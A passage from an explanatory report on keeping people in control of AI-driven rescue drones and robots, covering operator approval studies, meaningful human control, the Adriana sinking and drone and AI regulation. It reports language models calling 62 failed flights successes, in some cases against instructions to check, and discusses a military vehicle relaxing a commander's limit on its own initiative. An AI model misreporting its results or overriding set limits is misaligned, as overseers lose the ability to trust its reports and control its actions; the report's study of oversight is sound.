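Approval raised the success rate from 62 to 94 percent and added 76 seconds, a delay well worth accepting if the improvement holds outside the simulation. The comparison with handwritten programs matters much less, because rescue teams don't write Python code during a disaster. With only ten operators, the difference between 87 and 94 percent could also be due to chance.

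At least part of the gain probably came from people passing on new information during the mission, rather than from reading the plan. Half of the failures without approval came from wind zones that appeared at least a minute into the mission, so nobody could have found them in the plan before take-off. Ji and colleagues give the example of an operator who receives a weather alert and tells the system to avoid the north-west. An "approve" button would therefore be less useful in a copy of the design that left out the weather alert.

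Ji and colleagues report contradictory workload results, so it is unclear how much effort approval takes. Their results table gives a score of 28.3 out of 100 with approval and 42.8 without it, but their text says the score rose from 28.3 to 42.8 when people were added. They also write that confirmation "completely" removes the risk of model errors during execution, although 6 percent of the missions with approval failed.

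Merritt and colleagues' Danish prototypes also require the operator to preview and approve drone movements before they happen. Their NAMUR project is for search and rescue and firefighting, and PERSIST is for drones that watch industrial sites for long periods. Both use five specialised language-model agents. One interprets the operator's command, and the others handle scheduled events, locations, drone movements and summaries. Conventional software does the calculations, such as distances and routes.

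This division makes some mistakes easier to spot. The system remembers earlier commands, so an operator can say "move drone 5 to the main building" and later "now, move it to the nearest safe landing zone". If the model has taken "it" to mean another drone, the operator may notice the mistake in the preview. The researchers have demonstrated the system with real ground robots and drones, but they report no figures for errors, speed or plans that operators refused.

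*UAVGENT* (2026) gives the person less to approve. In its simulated forest searches, an officer sets the region, and a language model assigns each drone a place to inspect and then another if it finds nothing. This spares the officer many small decisions, most of which are easy to undo. But as soon as one drone detects the missing person, the model sends all the others to surround the spot. It makes sense for a person to approve that change of plan, because with the detection software in the earlier example, only 1 alert in 57 was real, and the whole search would have stopped 56 times for rocks and logs.

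### When approval becomes a formality

An operator can improve a plan by using information the model lacks or by noticing an error in the information it has. Neither is likely if the operator has only the model's summary, without a picture of the clue or a map. Approval then mainly makes the operator answerable for the model's decision.

The approval rate doesn't show whether an operator is checking plans carefully. If 95 plans out of 100 are good, a careful operator approves about 95, while a careless one approves all 100 and is still right 95 percent of the time. The two differ only on the five bad plans, so training exercises could include some plans that are wrong in known ways, such as a search on the far side of a river, and count how many the operator refuses.

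In the simulation by Ji and colleagues, operator approval prevented 32 of the 38 failures that would otherwise have occurred in every 100 missions, or 84 percent. If tired operators prevented only one failure in five, the success rate would be about 70 percent instead of 94. People tend to become complacent about systems that are usually right, and ten short trials per arrangement are too few to show whether operators would keep preventing 84 percent of failures over a season.

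Time pressure limits how many plans a person can check. Suppose the drones find 30 possible clues an hour and the Notre Dame check sends 43 percent of the resulting plans to a person, or about 13 an hour. If each takes two minutes to judge properly, the operator spends 26 minutes of every hour on them. Somebody with no other job could do that, but a commander who is also running a ground party could not. If every plan needed approval, reviewing them would take the full hour.

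Scheduled tasks make it harder to decide when to ask the operator for approval. In the Danish system, an operator can order all drones to return to base at 18:00 or request a measurement every weekday at 14:00. If the operator approves the flight when giving the order, a crane or helicopter may have arrived by the time the drones move. Asking for approval before each flight avoids this, but after many repetitions the operator will probably confirm without looking. For routine flights, it may be better to approve fixed limits once and have the software ask again only when something has changed.

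### What happened on real aircraft

Real flights with language models have been modest so far. In *Spatial-Semantic Reasoning using Large Language Models for Efficient UAV Search Operations* (2026), researchers asked a tiny drone "Where is my computer mouse?" in an arena of 8 by 10 metres. The drone detected a table, a chair and a monitor, searched mainly around the monitor and found the mouse. This is similar to looking for a lost hiker near water, but the researchers had mapped the room beforehand, and a mouse is very likely to be near a monitor.

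Ramos Silva and Burke used much newer models to fly real drones in August 2026. Of 27 scored trials, 25 succeeded, and in the other two the model reported that it was aborting. The tasks were simple, such as taking off, hovering and landing, or rolling an imaginary die to choose a direction and moving one metre that way, and none involved looking for a person. The drones flew inside a net, and a safety pilot could take over by radio.

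The longer simulated missions are more relevant to search, because the drone had to fly back and forth over an area for more than ten minutes. Nine models each supervised one such flight, and only three flights passed. When conventional software held the flight plan and tracked progress, a drone completed a survey of nearly 38 minutes even though the program controlling it was disconnected for four minutes. A drone in a canyon, where the radio link often fails, also needs to be able to continue its mission while disconnected.

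The models were also poor at keeping time. In 110 simulated flights, the researchers asked for a hover of about ten seconds, and the models produced hovers lasting from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds. Only 26 flights were within two seconds of the request. A rule such as "wait 50 seconds for the operator, then decide" should therefore run in ordinary code with a clock.

In 30 of the 62 failures that a model described as successes, the model was repeating a success message from the researchers' own control software. In ten of these, the software was at fault because it had wrongly reported a flight plan as completed. In the other 20, the message meant only that the drone had accepted a command, but the models took it as proof that the drone had arrived, although the software's instructions required them to check. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that the part of the system that keeps track of the mission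 should also report on it. For a search team, this means recording the ground covered from the drones' logged positions and camera coverage, never from the model's summary.

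## Keeping a person answerable for what the machine does

A log of a drone's positions shows where it flew but not who should answer for the flight. If software dismisses a missing hiker as a rock, the programmer can say that the team knew the error rate, the operator can say that the drone had the authority to decide, and the commander can say that the supplier had tested it. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, describes how each party can pass on responsibility like this. The blame then tends to fall on the operator nearest the machine, who becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

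### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is the requirement that a system respond to human reasons and that its actions be traceable to a person who understood them. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned it into these two conditions, adapted from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their everyday actions.

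The first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts on which those reasons depend. A system can get good results and still fail this condition. One image classifier told wolves from huskies without error, but it did so by detecting snow in the background. A search drone whose software had learned to detect red jackets rather than people would fail in the same way, because the searchers fly it to find people, whatever they are wearing.

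The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system meets two requirements. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them answerable for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets both requirements, even though everyone means well. The programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon.

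Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, a person can be responsible for what a drone does while out of contact because of a decision made before take-off. Conversely, an operator who presses "approve" whenever a light comes on is in the loop but may have no meaningful control.

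### One flight left and two possible victims

Suppose a second walker is now overdue in the canyon. The drone finds two warm patches, either of which may be a person, and then loses its radio link. It has enough battery to drop a blanket and a radio at only one of them before flying home.

| | Patch by the boulder | Patch by the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is a person | 80% | 40% |
| Gain in that person's chance of survival | 10 points | 25 points |
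| Lives saved on average | 0.08 | 0.10 |

A drone told to help the likeliest person flies to the boulder, while one told to save the most lives on average flies to the stream. To meet the tracking condition, the drone needs the rule that reflects what the searchers care about and facts that are still true. If a ground party reached the boulder five minutes after the link failed, the drone would still treat that patch as unattended. A team could reduce this problem by having the drone first climb to try to regain contact, and by setting a time after which the instruction lapses.

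Whether the drone's turn can be traced to a person depends on where the rule behind it came from. If the rule was a factory setting that the commander never saw, the commander did not understand what the drone might do, and the engineer who chose the setting probably never expected to answer for this search. If the commander chose the rule at the briefing, knowing that canyon walls block radio signals, the turn traces back to the commander even though nobody was in contact with the drone at the time.

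*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) similarly reserves all moral decisions for people but lets a machine carry out decisions that people have already made. It also warns against giving people impossible tasks, such as suddenly taking back control of a self-driving car in difficult traffic. If the drone's link came back for ten seconds and the drone prompted the operator to choose between the patches, the operator would become answerable for a choice without having had time to look at the pictures.

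A harder problem remains even if the link works and the commander has plenty of time. Suppose both patches are certainly people, one a child who is cold but conscious and the other a volunteer searcher with a serious injury. The commander may find that neither has the stronger claim. Their claims needn't be exactly equal, since a small advantage, such as reaching the child a minute sooner, would decide between equal claims but may well not decide this case. A system can't simply follow the balance of reasons when the balance favours neither option. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that such cases are common and that accounts of tracking have neglected them.

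Scoring each reason would produce an answer, but it assumes that all the reasons fit on one scale, as the table above did by reducing everything to lives saved on average. Kozlovski discusses two other proposals from philosophy. One is to pick a more precise version of the standard, somewhat arbitrarily, and apply it. The other, from Ruth Chang, is that a person can commit to one of the options and so create a reason for choosing it. Kozlovski doesn't settle which is right.

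Under either proposal, a rescue commander still has to make decisions that the software can't settle with more computation. The commander might decide beforehand that children come first, or even that the drone should choose at random. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that people who knowingly settle an important matter with a coin toss are answerable for the outcome. A random choice that the commander ordered would therefore meet the tracing condition, but the same choice caused by a software fault would not.

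### A robot that hands over moral decisions

A commander can't settle every such choice before a fire. Another approach is for the robot to recognise a morally sensitive decision when it arises and hand it to a person, while making routine decisions itself. Rotterdam's fire brigade already sends robots into buildings too dangerous for firefighters, though firefighters mostly drive them by remote control.

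*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) reports a discussion among five experts in law, engineering, human factors and computer science about how to measure whether such an arrangement keeps people in control. The discussion lasted about an hour and a half, and no robot took part. The experts thought control was a matter of degree and that a single good or bad outcome proved little. They paid most attention to the hit rate, which is how often the operator notices and takes back a sensitive decision that the robot wrongly kept. All five regarded misses caused by an overloaded operator as a sign that control was lacking.

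The experiment followed a year later in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025), where 72 people supervised two simulated robots in a simple computer game. Each robot searched 14 burning offices for victims in a task lasting up to 15 minutes. Occasionally it faced decisions such as whether to switch from rescuing people to fighting the fire, or whether to send in firefighters.

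The robot estimated how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6. To build the estimates, the researchers asked expert firefighters which features of a fire mattered, had 54 people rate example situations, and fitted a formula to the ratings for each kind of decision. For the choice between rescuing people and fighting the fire, it was

M = 0.37 + V + 0.002 × R + L

- **V** is 0 if there are no victims, 3.74 if their number is unknown, 4.63 if there is one and 4.65 if there are several.
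- **R** is the number of minutes before the building may collapse.
- **L** is 0.39 if nobody has found the source of the fire, and otherwise 0.

With an unknown number of victims, 100 minutes left and the source found, M is 4.31. The people who rated the examples became uncomfortable with a robot deciding once M reached about 4.2. The researchers therefore set one robot to hand over decisions above 3.5 and the other only those above 5.0, so only the first would hand over this decision. Participants could always take a decision from the robot or give it back.

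The formula for sending in a firefighter to rescue a badly injured victim gives stranger results. When the building is above the safe temperature and the victim is far from the source of the fire, the formula is 6.47 − 0.05 × R, where R is the number of minutes left. With 30 minutes left the result is 4.97, so the more autonomous robot would decide by itself whether to risk a firefighter's life. With 60 minutes left it is 3.47, and both robots would decide by themselves. This is less alarming in the game, because the simulated firefighters turned back if conditions were too dangerous, but real firefighters might not know in time.

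To measure control, the researchers gave each participant five scores: how much control they felt they had, how well they knew the situation, how well they understood the robot, how appropriately they intervened, and how morally responsible they felt. They measured knowledge of the situation and understanding of the robot by pausing the game and asking questions. The final score was the lowest of the five, so a participant who felt in control but didn't understand the robot would still score badly.

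| | Hands over above 3.5 | Hands over above 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions given to the person | 71% | 19% |
| Average control score | 51% | 47% |
| Trust in the robot's morality, out of 7 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Trust in its ability, out of 7 | 5.9 | 5.7 |

The differences in control and moral trust were statistically significant, but the difference in trust in ability was not. Participants also overrode the more autonomous robot more often. The four-point gain in control is small given that participants made nearly four times the share of decisions with the less autonomous robot, and the scoring probably accounts for some of that gain. With the more autonomous robot, participants lost marks if they failed to take back decisions rated 4.2 or higher, which the other robot had already handed over.

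More worryingly, participants took these decisions back in only 27 percent of the cases where the researchers' threshold required it. The most frequent weak point, accounting for 39 percent of the final scores, was that people did not understand the robot well enough. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed that the two robots differed in how much they handed over.

Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer more involvement to more autonomy. Of the 38 participants who noticed the difference between the two robots, 22 preferred the one that handed over more, 11 preferred the other and five had no preference. Those 22 were less than a third of all participants.

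The researchers also varied what the robot told people when it allocated a decision. Some saw only the sensitivity score, some also saw how much each feature had added to it, and some saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. Those who saw the consequences took more decisions for themselves, particularly the sensitive ones. The effect was modest and did not clearly raise the overall control score. Showing consequences is still better than showing a breakdown of the sensitivity score, at least if the aim is to get a passive supervisor to act.

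In interviews with 22 of the participants, those who had left the decisions to the robot mostly described it as competent, predictable and ethical. Among those who had taken decisions back, four people who saw the breakdown and five who saw the consequences gave human control or responsibility as a reason, but nobody who saw only the score did. One of the five said that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions".

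The participants came from the researchers' university and personal contacts, and nearly all were under 35. An experienced fire officer might take back more decisions, or might be too busy with the radio to take back any. The threshold of 4.2 measures what people find comfortable, which may differ from what they ought to decide. Even so, the results are evidence against relying on a right to override as the main safeguard, because most people didn't use it when it mattered.

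### Command by stated intent

Armies have long had to rely on subordinates who are out of contact. Under an approach called mission command, the commander states the purpose, the limits and the desired result, and the subordinate works out how to achieve it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating autonomous machines the same way. It defines control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, and argues that such control fails when an enemy jams the link or events move too fast. Under its proposal, a person commands the machine by setting its purpose and limits, and the machine controls the details.

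A fictional casualty evacuation illustrates this. A soldier is badly wounded, and enemy missiles make it too dangerous to send an aircraft. The commander decides to use an autonomous ground vehicle, which offers three routes: a fast one in the open, a partly covered one, and a well-hidden one that is steep and slow. The commander chooses the second and orders the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report if its risk of detection rises above the normal limit. If leaving the route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time, it must notify the commander and make a recommendation.

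1. The vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 to 3 percent to the journey, so it goes ahead and informs the commander.
2. A fallen tree blocks the track. The detour adds 7 percent, so the vehicle sends a message asking for guidance.
3. The message fails to get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, on the grounds that the commander wanted to save the soldier's life, stay hidden and avoid delay.
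4. Partway through the detour the commander receives the message and approves it.

The third step matters most because the vehicle relaxes a limit that the commander had set. Hepworth and colleagues present this as the kind of initiative a good human subordinate would show. Their example makes that easy to accept, because they chose an outcome in which the vehicle exceeds the limit by little more than a minute on an hour's journey and the soldier reaches the surgeons. The same reasoning could justify a detour of 70 percent or a short cut past an enemy position, and the order doesn't limit how far the vehicle can take it. The commander's approval is not much of a safeguard either, because it came after the vehicle had acted.

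A better order would distinguish limits the vehicle may relax if it loses contact from those it may not. For the hiker search, the commander might tell the drone to find the man before midnight, to go to the stream first if the link fails, and to take up to ten extra minutes if it sees someone moving. It must never enter the airspace where the helicopter is working. Hepworth and colleagues credit the phrase "meaningful human command" to Devitt, whose earlier version is similar. It consists of instructions written in advance, modelled on those patients leave for their doctors.

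### When nobody could foresee the particular act

The obvious objection to broad delegation is that nobody may be able to foresee what the machine will do. The commander in the story could not have known about the tree or the dust. If the detour had taken the vehicle into a minefield, the commander could reasonably say that no one had ordered it to go there, and the programmer could say that the software had followed the commander's intent.

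Hepworth and colleagues concede that people may not always be able to predict the machine's actions, but argue that they can shape its range of actions instead. Designers and soldiers agree on the constraints and preferences, testers certify the vehicle for that type of mission, and commanders train with it until they know its limitations. They add that somebody always decides to deploy the machine, so a chain of responsibility always exists.

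The first part of this reply is fairly good. Tracing requires someone to understand what a system can do and its possible effects, but not to predict each act. A commander who sends a human medic along a covered route can't predict every turn either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a similar argument by Roorda, who holds that careful planning before an attack can keep a weapon under control even if nobody supervises the attack itself. They agree that people don't have to exercise control at the last moment, but they doubt that procedures alone suffice. A commander would have to judge the machine's accuracy, its behaviour in that place, the chance of enemy interference and the operators' training, among other things, and requiring commanders to know all this doesn't ensure that they do.

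The second part of the reply is weaker. The case of the programmers and the commanders also involved a chain of people, none of whom met both requirements. Hepworth and colleagues would also hold the military unit as a whole accountable, whereas tracing requires at least one individual. Although an inquiry can criticise a unit, the unit can't check before take-off whether it understands the drone.

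A team could use exercises to test whether a commander can predict what a drone will do. Before the flight, the trainer shows the commander ten things the drone might do under its orders after losing its link, five of which it would actually do, and asks which ones to expect. A commander who can't tell them apart has delegated too much or hasn't had enough training with that drone.

The two positions are closer than the change from "control" to "command" suggests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven never required constant supervision, so a statement of intent could meet both of their conditions if it were well written, though a vague one would meet neither.

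### Deciding that a sighting is a distress case

A search begins with someone already missing, but surveillance may reveal people in danger whom nobody has reported. Someone must then decide to treat the sighting as distress before a rescue can begin. The international convention on maritime search and rescue defines distress as reasonable certainty that people face grave and imminent danger and need immediate help. Software can count the people on a deck and measure a boat's speed, but it takes judgement to decide whether an overloaded boat that is still moving fits that definition.

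It makes sense to give people unequal powers over this decision. Software could raise an alert but never close one. The person watching the screen could declare a suspected distress case without asking a superior, since an unnecessary launch usually does much less harm than missing a boat in distress. Only the rescue coordinator, who knows which ships are nearby and the weather forecast, could decide that no help is needed, and would have to record why.

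Keeping a person answerable is harder when one organization does the surveillance and another does the rescue. On 13 June 2023, an aircraft from Frontex, the EU border agency, saw the Adriana, a badly overcrowded fishing boat, in the part of the Mediterranean where Greece coordinates rescues. The aircraft sent information to the authorities and left to refuel. The boat sank that night, and more than 600 people died. The European Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of EU bodies, published her findings on Frontex's role in February 2024.

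The Ombudsman found that Frontex had offered four times to help with further aerial surveillance and that the Greek authorities had not replied. Frontex needed their permission to return to the boat at critical times. It did not broadcast a mayday relay, which passes on a distress alert to all ships nearby, and it lacked internal guidelines on when to do so. She nevertheless concluded that Frontex had followed the rules that applied to it.

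People made all of these decisions, including where to send the drone. According to Frontex, the Greek authorities also asked it to send a drone to another emergency, south of Crete, and the drone reached the Adriana's last known position only after the boat had sunk. The Greek coastguard said that those on board had refused help and wanted to sail on to Italy, but a refusal is only one piece of evidence about whether a boat is safe. Better detection software would have changed little, because the watchers had already found the boat.

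Longo would call this an active responsibility gap, in which nobody is sufficiently aware, able and motivated to prevent the harm. The watcher had pictures but no authority over the rescue, and the coordinator who did have it did not take up the offers of more pictures, so each could blame the other. Automating the watch would probably widen the gap, because a watcher whose system forwards thousands of sightings can say it passed everything on.

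One remedy is to treat a sighting like a drone's question to its operator, with a set action if no reply comes. The watcher would send the sighting to a named officer, who would have to accept it or give a reason for refusing within, say, ten minutes. If the officer did neither, the watcher would have the authority to alert nearby ships directly. Both bodies would have to agree to this before the first patrol, and the watching body would have to name the person responsible for that alert.

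## Rules on who must supervise

A rescue team has to know who may legally supervise a drone, and how many drones one person may supervise at once, before it can name the person answerable for it. The law differs between countries and between aircraft and ships, and several of the rules people cite are not yet binding.

| Rule | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Part 107 | Small drones in the United States | In force |
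| Part 108 | US drone flights beyond the pilot's sight | Proposed, with a final rule due on 7 December |
| Regulation (EU) 2019/947 | Drone flights in the European Union | In force |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | AI for listed sensitive uses, and AI built into some products | Start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively |
| MASS Code | Autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships | Voluntary since 1 July 2026 |

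### One pilot for each drone in the United States

The FAA finalised Part 107, its rules for drones of up to 55 pounds, in 2016 and amended them in 2021, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. Every flight needs a remote pilot in command, who holds an FAA certificate, is directly responsible for the flight and has the final say over it. The pilot must make sure the drone would pose no undue hazard if it went out of control. The pilot must also be able to see the drone without binoculars throughout the flight, although an observer may do the watching.

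Section 107.35 bars anyone from acting as pilot or observer for more than one drone at a time. This applies however well the drones fly themselves, so one person may not fly five drones even if the calculated fan-out is five. Night flying is less restricted. Since the 2021 amendment, it has required only a pilot with the right training and a flashing light on the drone visible from three miles away.

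An agency can ask the FAA to waive its line-of-sight rule and its limit on drones per person if the agency can show that it would still fly safely. A police or fire department can also fly its drones as public aircraft, a legal category for government work that includes search and rescue. The department then decides whether its pilots are qualified, and the FAA sets the conditions for flying in a certificate. Volunteers don't qualify for this category just because they are looking for a missing person.

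Part 107 also lets a pilot break its rules as far as needed to handle an emergency in flight. A missing hiker is an emergency on the ground, so this exception doesn't allow a team to launch six drones with one pilot.

*Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, says that flights beyond visual line of sight depend on a "patchwork of waivers and exemptions". One advantage of waivers for oversight is that the FAA can consider the particular agency, place and drones before it allows one person to fly several at once. But the rule itself does not include a test of whether that person could intervene in time.

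### The posts that Part 108 would create

On 7 August 2025, the FAA published its proposed Part 108, which would replace most of these individual permissions. Congress had given the agency 16 months from publication to issue a final rule. On 3 December 2026, the rule was still with the White House office that had been reviewing it since July, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

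The proposal covers drones of up to 1,320 pounds flying no higher than 400 feet above the ground (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*). NBAA (2025), the US business aviation association, lists public safety among the uses that would no longer need a waiver. Lower-risk operators would get a permit fairly quickly. Those with heavier or faster drones, or larger fleets, would need a certificate, which involves a stricter review, a training programme and a formal safety management system.

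Each certificate holder would have to appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for safety, compliance and adequate staff training, and a flight coordinator, who would oversee individual flights. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. Part 107 makes one certified pilot responsible for each flight, whereas Part 108 would move much of that responsibility to the organisation.

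Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) lists limits on flight coordinators among the proposed staffing rules. These limits are not yet law, and the FAA can still change them in the final rule. Until that rule takes effect, a fire service that wants one person to fly several drones needs a waiver or a suitable certificate as a public operator.

The proposal would also require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position, including rescue helicopters, to give way to drones in some circumstances, Ryan reports. The exceptions near airports and heliports wouldn't cover a helicopter landing beside an injured hiker far from either. The FAA reopened this part of the proposal for comment in January 2026, and congressional auditors later found gaps in the agency's planning for how crewed and uncrewed aircraft would communicate and avoid each other. A search team shouldn't rely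 on right-of-way rules to keep its drones clear of its own helicopter.

### Risk assessment in Europe

European rules set fewer fixed limits and leave more to the aviation authority in each country. Under Regulation 2019/947, a low-risk flight within the pilot's sight needs no prior authorisation. A flight beyond the pilot's sight normally does, and the operator must submit a risk assessment with the application. The assessment must describe the place, the aircraft and the crew, including each person's role, training and recent experience.

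The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA. It works roughly as follows:

1. The operator rates the risk to people on the ground from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below.
2. The operator may lower that rating by taking precautions, such as fitting a parachute.
3. The operator rates the risk of meeting a crewed aircraft, and may lower this too, for example by reserving the airspace.
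4. The two ratings together give a level from I to VI.
5. The higher the level, the stronger the evidence that the operator must provide about the drone, the procedures and the crew.

The method rates the danger that the drone poses to others. A flight over an empty canyon at night scores low for risk to people on the ground, but a helicopter in the same search raises the risk of encountering a crewed aircraft. The method doesn't rate the risk of overlooking the hiker, so an operation can pass easily even if it searches poorly.

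Much public rescue work falls outside these rules. Regulation 2018/1139, the EU's basic aviation law, excludes police, search and rescue, firefighting, border control and coastguard flights that a public body carries out or commissions under a member state's responsibility. National law applies to these flights unless the state chooses to apply the EU rules. Two teams could therefore fly the same drone over the same mountain under different rules if only one is working for the state.

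### When the AI Act treats rescue software as high-risk

The EU's AI Act regulates software according to its intended use. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

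The Act's list of high-risk uses covers only some of what a rescue or surveillance team does.

| Use of the software | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Sorting emergency calls, or setting priorities for sending police, fire or medical crews | High-risk |
| Detecting or identifying people for border control | High-risk |
| Judging the reliability of evidence, or a person's risk of offending, for the police | High-risk |
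| Identifying people at a distance by their faces | High-risk, and largely banned for live police use in public places |
| Marking warm patches that may be people, without identifying anyone, in a search | Not listed as such |
| Streaming video from a police drone with no analysis of the people in it | Not listed |
| Any use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Outside the Act |

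The ban on live face recognition has an exception for police searches for missing people, but the police need authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an urgent case they may start without it, but must apply within 24 hours.

The classification depends more on the purpose than on the software. A program that detects people in boats is high-risk if a coastguard uses it for border control, but may not be if the coastguard uses it only to find people in distress. A patrol flight such as the one that found the Adriana serves both purposes.

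Search software can also become high-risk as a team gives it more to do. Marking a warm patch isn't on the list of high-risk uses, but a program that decides which patch rescuers should climb to first arguably sets priorities for dispatching emergency crews. The Act exempts some preparatory work, so the supplier could argue that the program only prepares a decision for the commander. That argument is weaker if the commander almost always follows the program's ranking.

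The military exclusion also depends on use. The Act does not cover a navy's search drone while the navy uses it exclusively for defence. If the navy lends the drone to a civilian rescue service, the Act applies to the drone's software, although the software may not be high-risk.

### Oversight duties that start in 2027 and 2028

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. For stand-alone systems, such as dispatch software, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For systems embedded in products, they start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) explains that the delay gives companies time to get the technical standards that turn legal requirements into working procedures. Other parts of the Act, including the limits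 on face recognition, already apply.

The same regulation narrows the definition of a "safety component", which is one way AI in a product becomes high-risk. The software must now have the purpose of preventing or reducing risks to people or property, and the provider determines that purpose. Software meant solely to assist users or improve performance doesn't count. A program that keeps a robot from running into people would count, but a maker might describe a very similar program as driver assistance. The definition therefore gives makers a reason to understate their software's role in safety.

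Article 14 has little direct effect on a drone's flight software, because the EU regulates AI in aircraft mainly through aviation law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes a similar change for machinery, which would include most ground rescue robots. The EU has also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that people working with AI understood it well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

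### Ships without a crew

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, adopted a voluntary code for maritime autonomous surface ships, the MASS Code, in May 2026. IMO plans to adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

Under the code in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), each ship should have exactly one human master at any time, whether it is sailing autonomously or under remote control. The master may work from a control centre on land, and different masters may take turns during a voyage. The master should always have the means to intervene, and the override should be simple, immediate, and independent of the system it overrides.

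The code also covers handovers. Only one place should be able to control the ship at a time, both places should show which one has control, and the system should transfer all necessary information before the new master takes over. If the drone lost near Nogales had met that standard, its second console would have matched the first before the pilot switched to it.

The code sets no maximum number of ships per master. Each ship needs its own document stating the minimum crew, including those on land. A centre with several ships also needs an overall watch plan, which the governments that issued the documents must approve. If a centre approved for one ship adds a second, the government may need to reconsider the approval. This is a sensible way to prevent a centre from spreading the same staff over more and more ships, but it leaves each government to decide where to set the limit.

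Under international law, a ship's master who learns of people in distress at sea must go to help them if the ship can, or record the reason for not going. This duty still applies when the master is on land. The code calls for a rescue plan for each ship, rescue equipment that works without a crew, safe accommodation for survivors, and a way for survivors to talk to the control centre.

A crewless ship can therefore relay a distress call, stand by, or put out a raft or ladder. The code doesn't specify how it would recover people who are unconscious or too cold to climb, who most need a crew's help. Under the code, the master should also be on board if anyone else is, which is impossible when a crewless ship picks up survivors in mid-ocean. The drafters probably didn't mean this to apply to survivors, but they should say so before the code becomes binding.

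The code applies to cargo ships and excludes warships and government ships on non-commercial service, so it largely leaves out the vessels most likely to search for people in distress. For example, it would not have covered the Corsair that rescued the helicopter crew off Oman, even if the rescue had happened after 1 July.

### One supervisor and six drones at night

Suppose one person wants to supervise six small drones searching for the hiker after dark. The drones fly their own patterns, some behind ridges, while software marks warm patches and ranks them for the ground party.

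| Question | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| May one person fly all six? | Not under Part 107 without a waiver | Only if the authorisation allows it |
| May the drones go out of sight? | Only with a waiver | Only with an authorisation |
| What does flying at night require? | Training and a light visible from three miles | Cover in the risk assessment, and a green flashing light |
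| What if a public rescue service runs the search? | It can fly under its own FAA certificate | National law applies instead |
| Who must oversee the ranking software? | Aviation rules don't cover it | Trained staff, probably, but only from December 2027 |

Without a waiver, the US team needs six pilots, each within sight of one drone. The supervisor can still direct the pilots by radio, so the search takes at least seven people, and the drones can't follow the canyon round a bend. A European volunteer group might get permission to run the whole search with one pilot, but it would have to prepare its case beforehand, because a risk assessment is hard to write during an urgent search.

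The US rule is easier to check because an inspector can count the pilots, but it is crude, since it applies the same requirement to six drones hovering over a field and six flying between cliffs. The European approach allows different requirements for these cases, but it depends on how well the authority judges the evidence about the supervisor.

Neither approach sets a time within which the supervisor must be able to act. Suppose a drone's map is wrong and the drone is flying at 10 metres per second towards a rock wall 300 metres away, so it will hit the wall in 30 seconds. If the supervisor has six drones, and each needs 15 seconds of attention after about a minute alone, the queueing calculation used earlier for five drones gives an average wait of 27 seconds. A supervisor who then takes 5 seconds to recognise the danger and stop the drone would be 2 seconds too late. A pilot with only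 one drone would have 25 seconds to spare.

An alarm that goes to the front of the queue would solve this particular problem if the drone detects the wall. But the supervisor in the example has the legal power to stop the drone and still can't do it in time. Part 107 makes a pilot responsible for one drone but doesn't require anyone to measure how quickly that pilot notices trouble. Article 14 requires a means of stopping the system, and the MASS Code requires "ample time" to take over, but neither specifies how many seconds. In the firefighting experiment described earlier, most people didn't take back sensitive decisions even when they had the power and the time.

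### Making the case that a flight is safe enough

A safety case could fill this gap. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an operation is safe enough under stated conditions. The nuclear, rail and oil industries have long used safety cases. The operator starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one.

Writing a safety case from scratch takes too long for a small drone flight. Hunter, Gohar and colleagues (2025), in *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces*, propose a template that software fills in for each request to enter controlled airspace. Their partial model of pilots, aircraft, missions and weather already allows 288,202 combinations. The template's main claim is that the flight will be safe in the requested airspace, and it offers two ways to support that claim.

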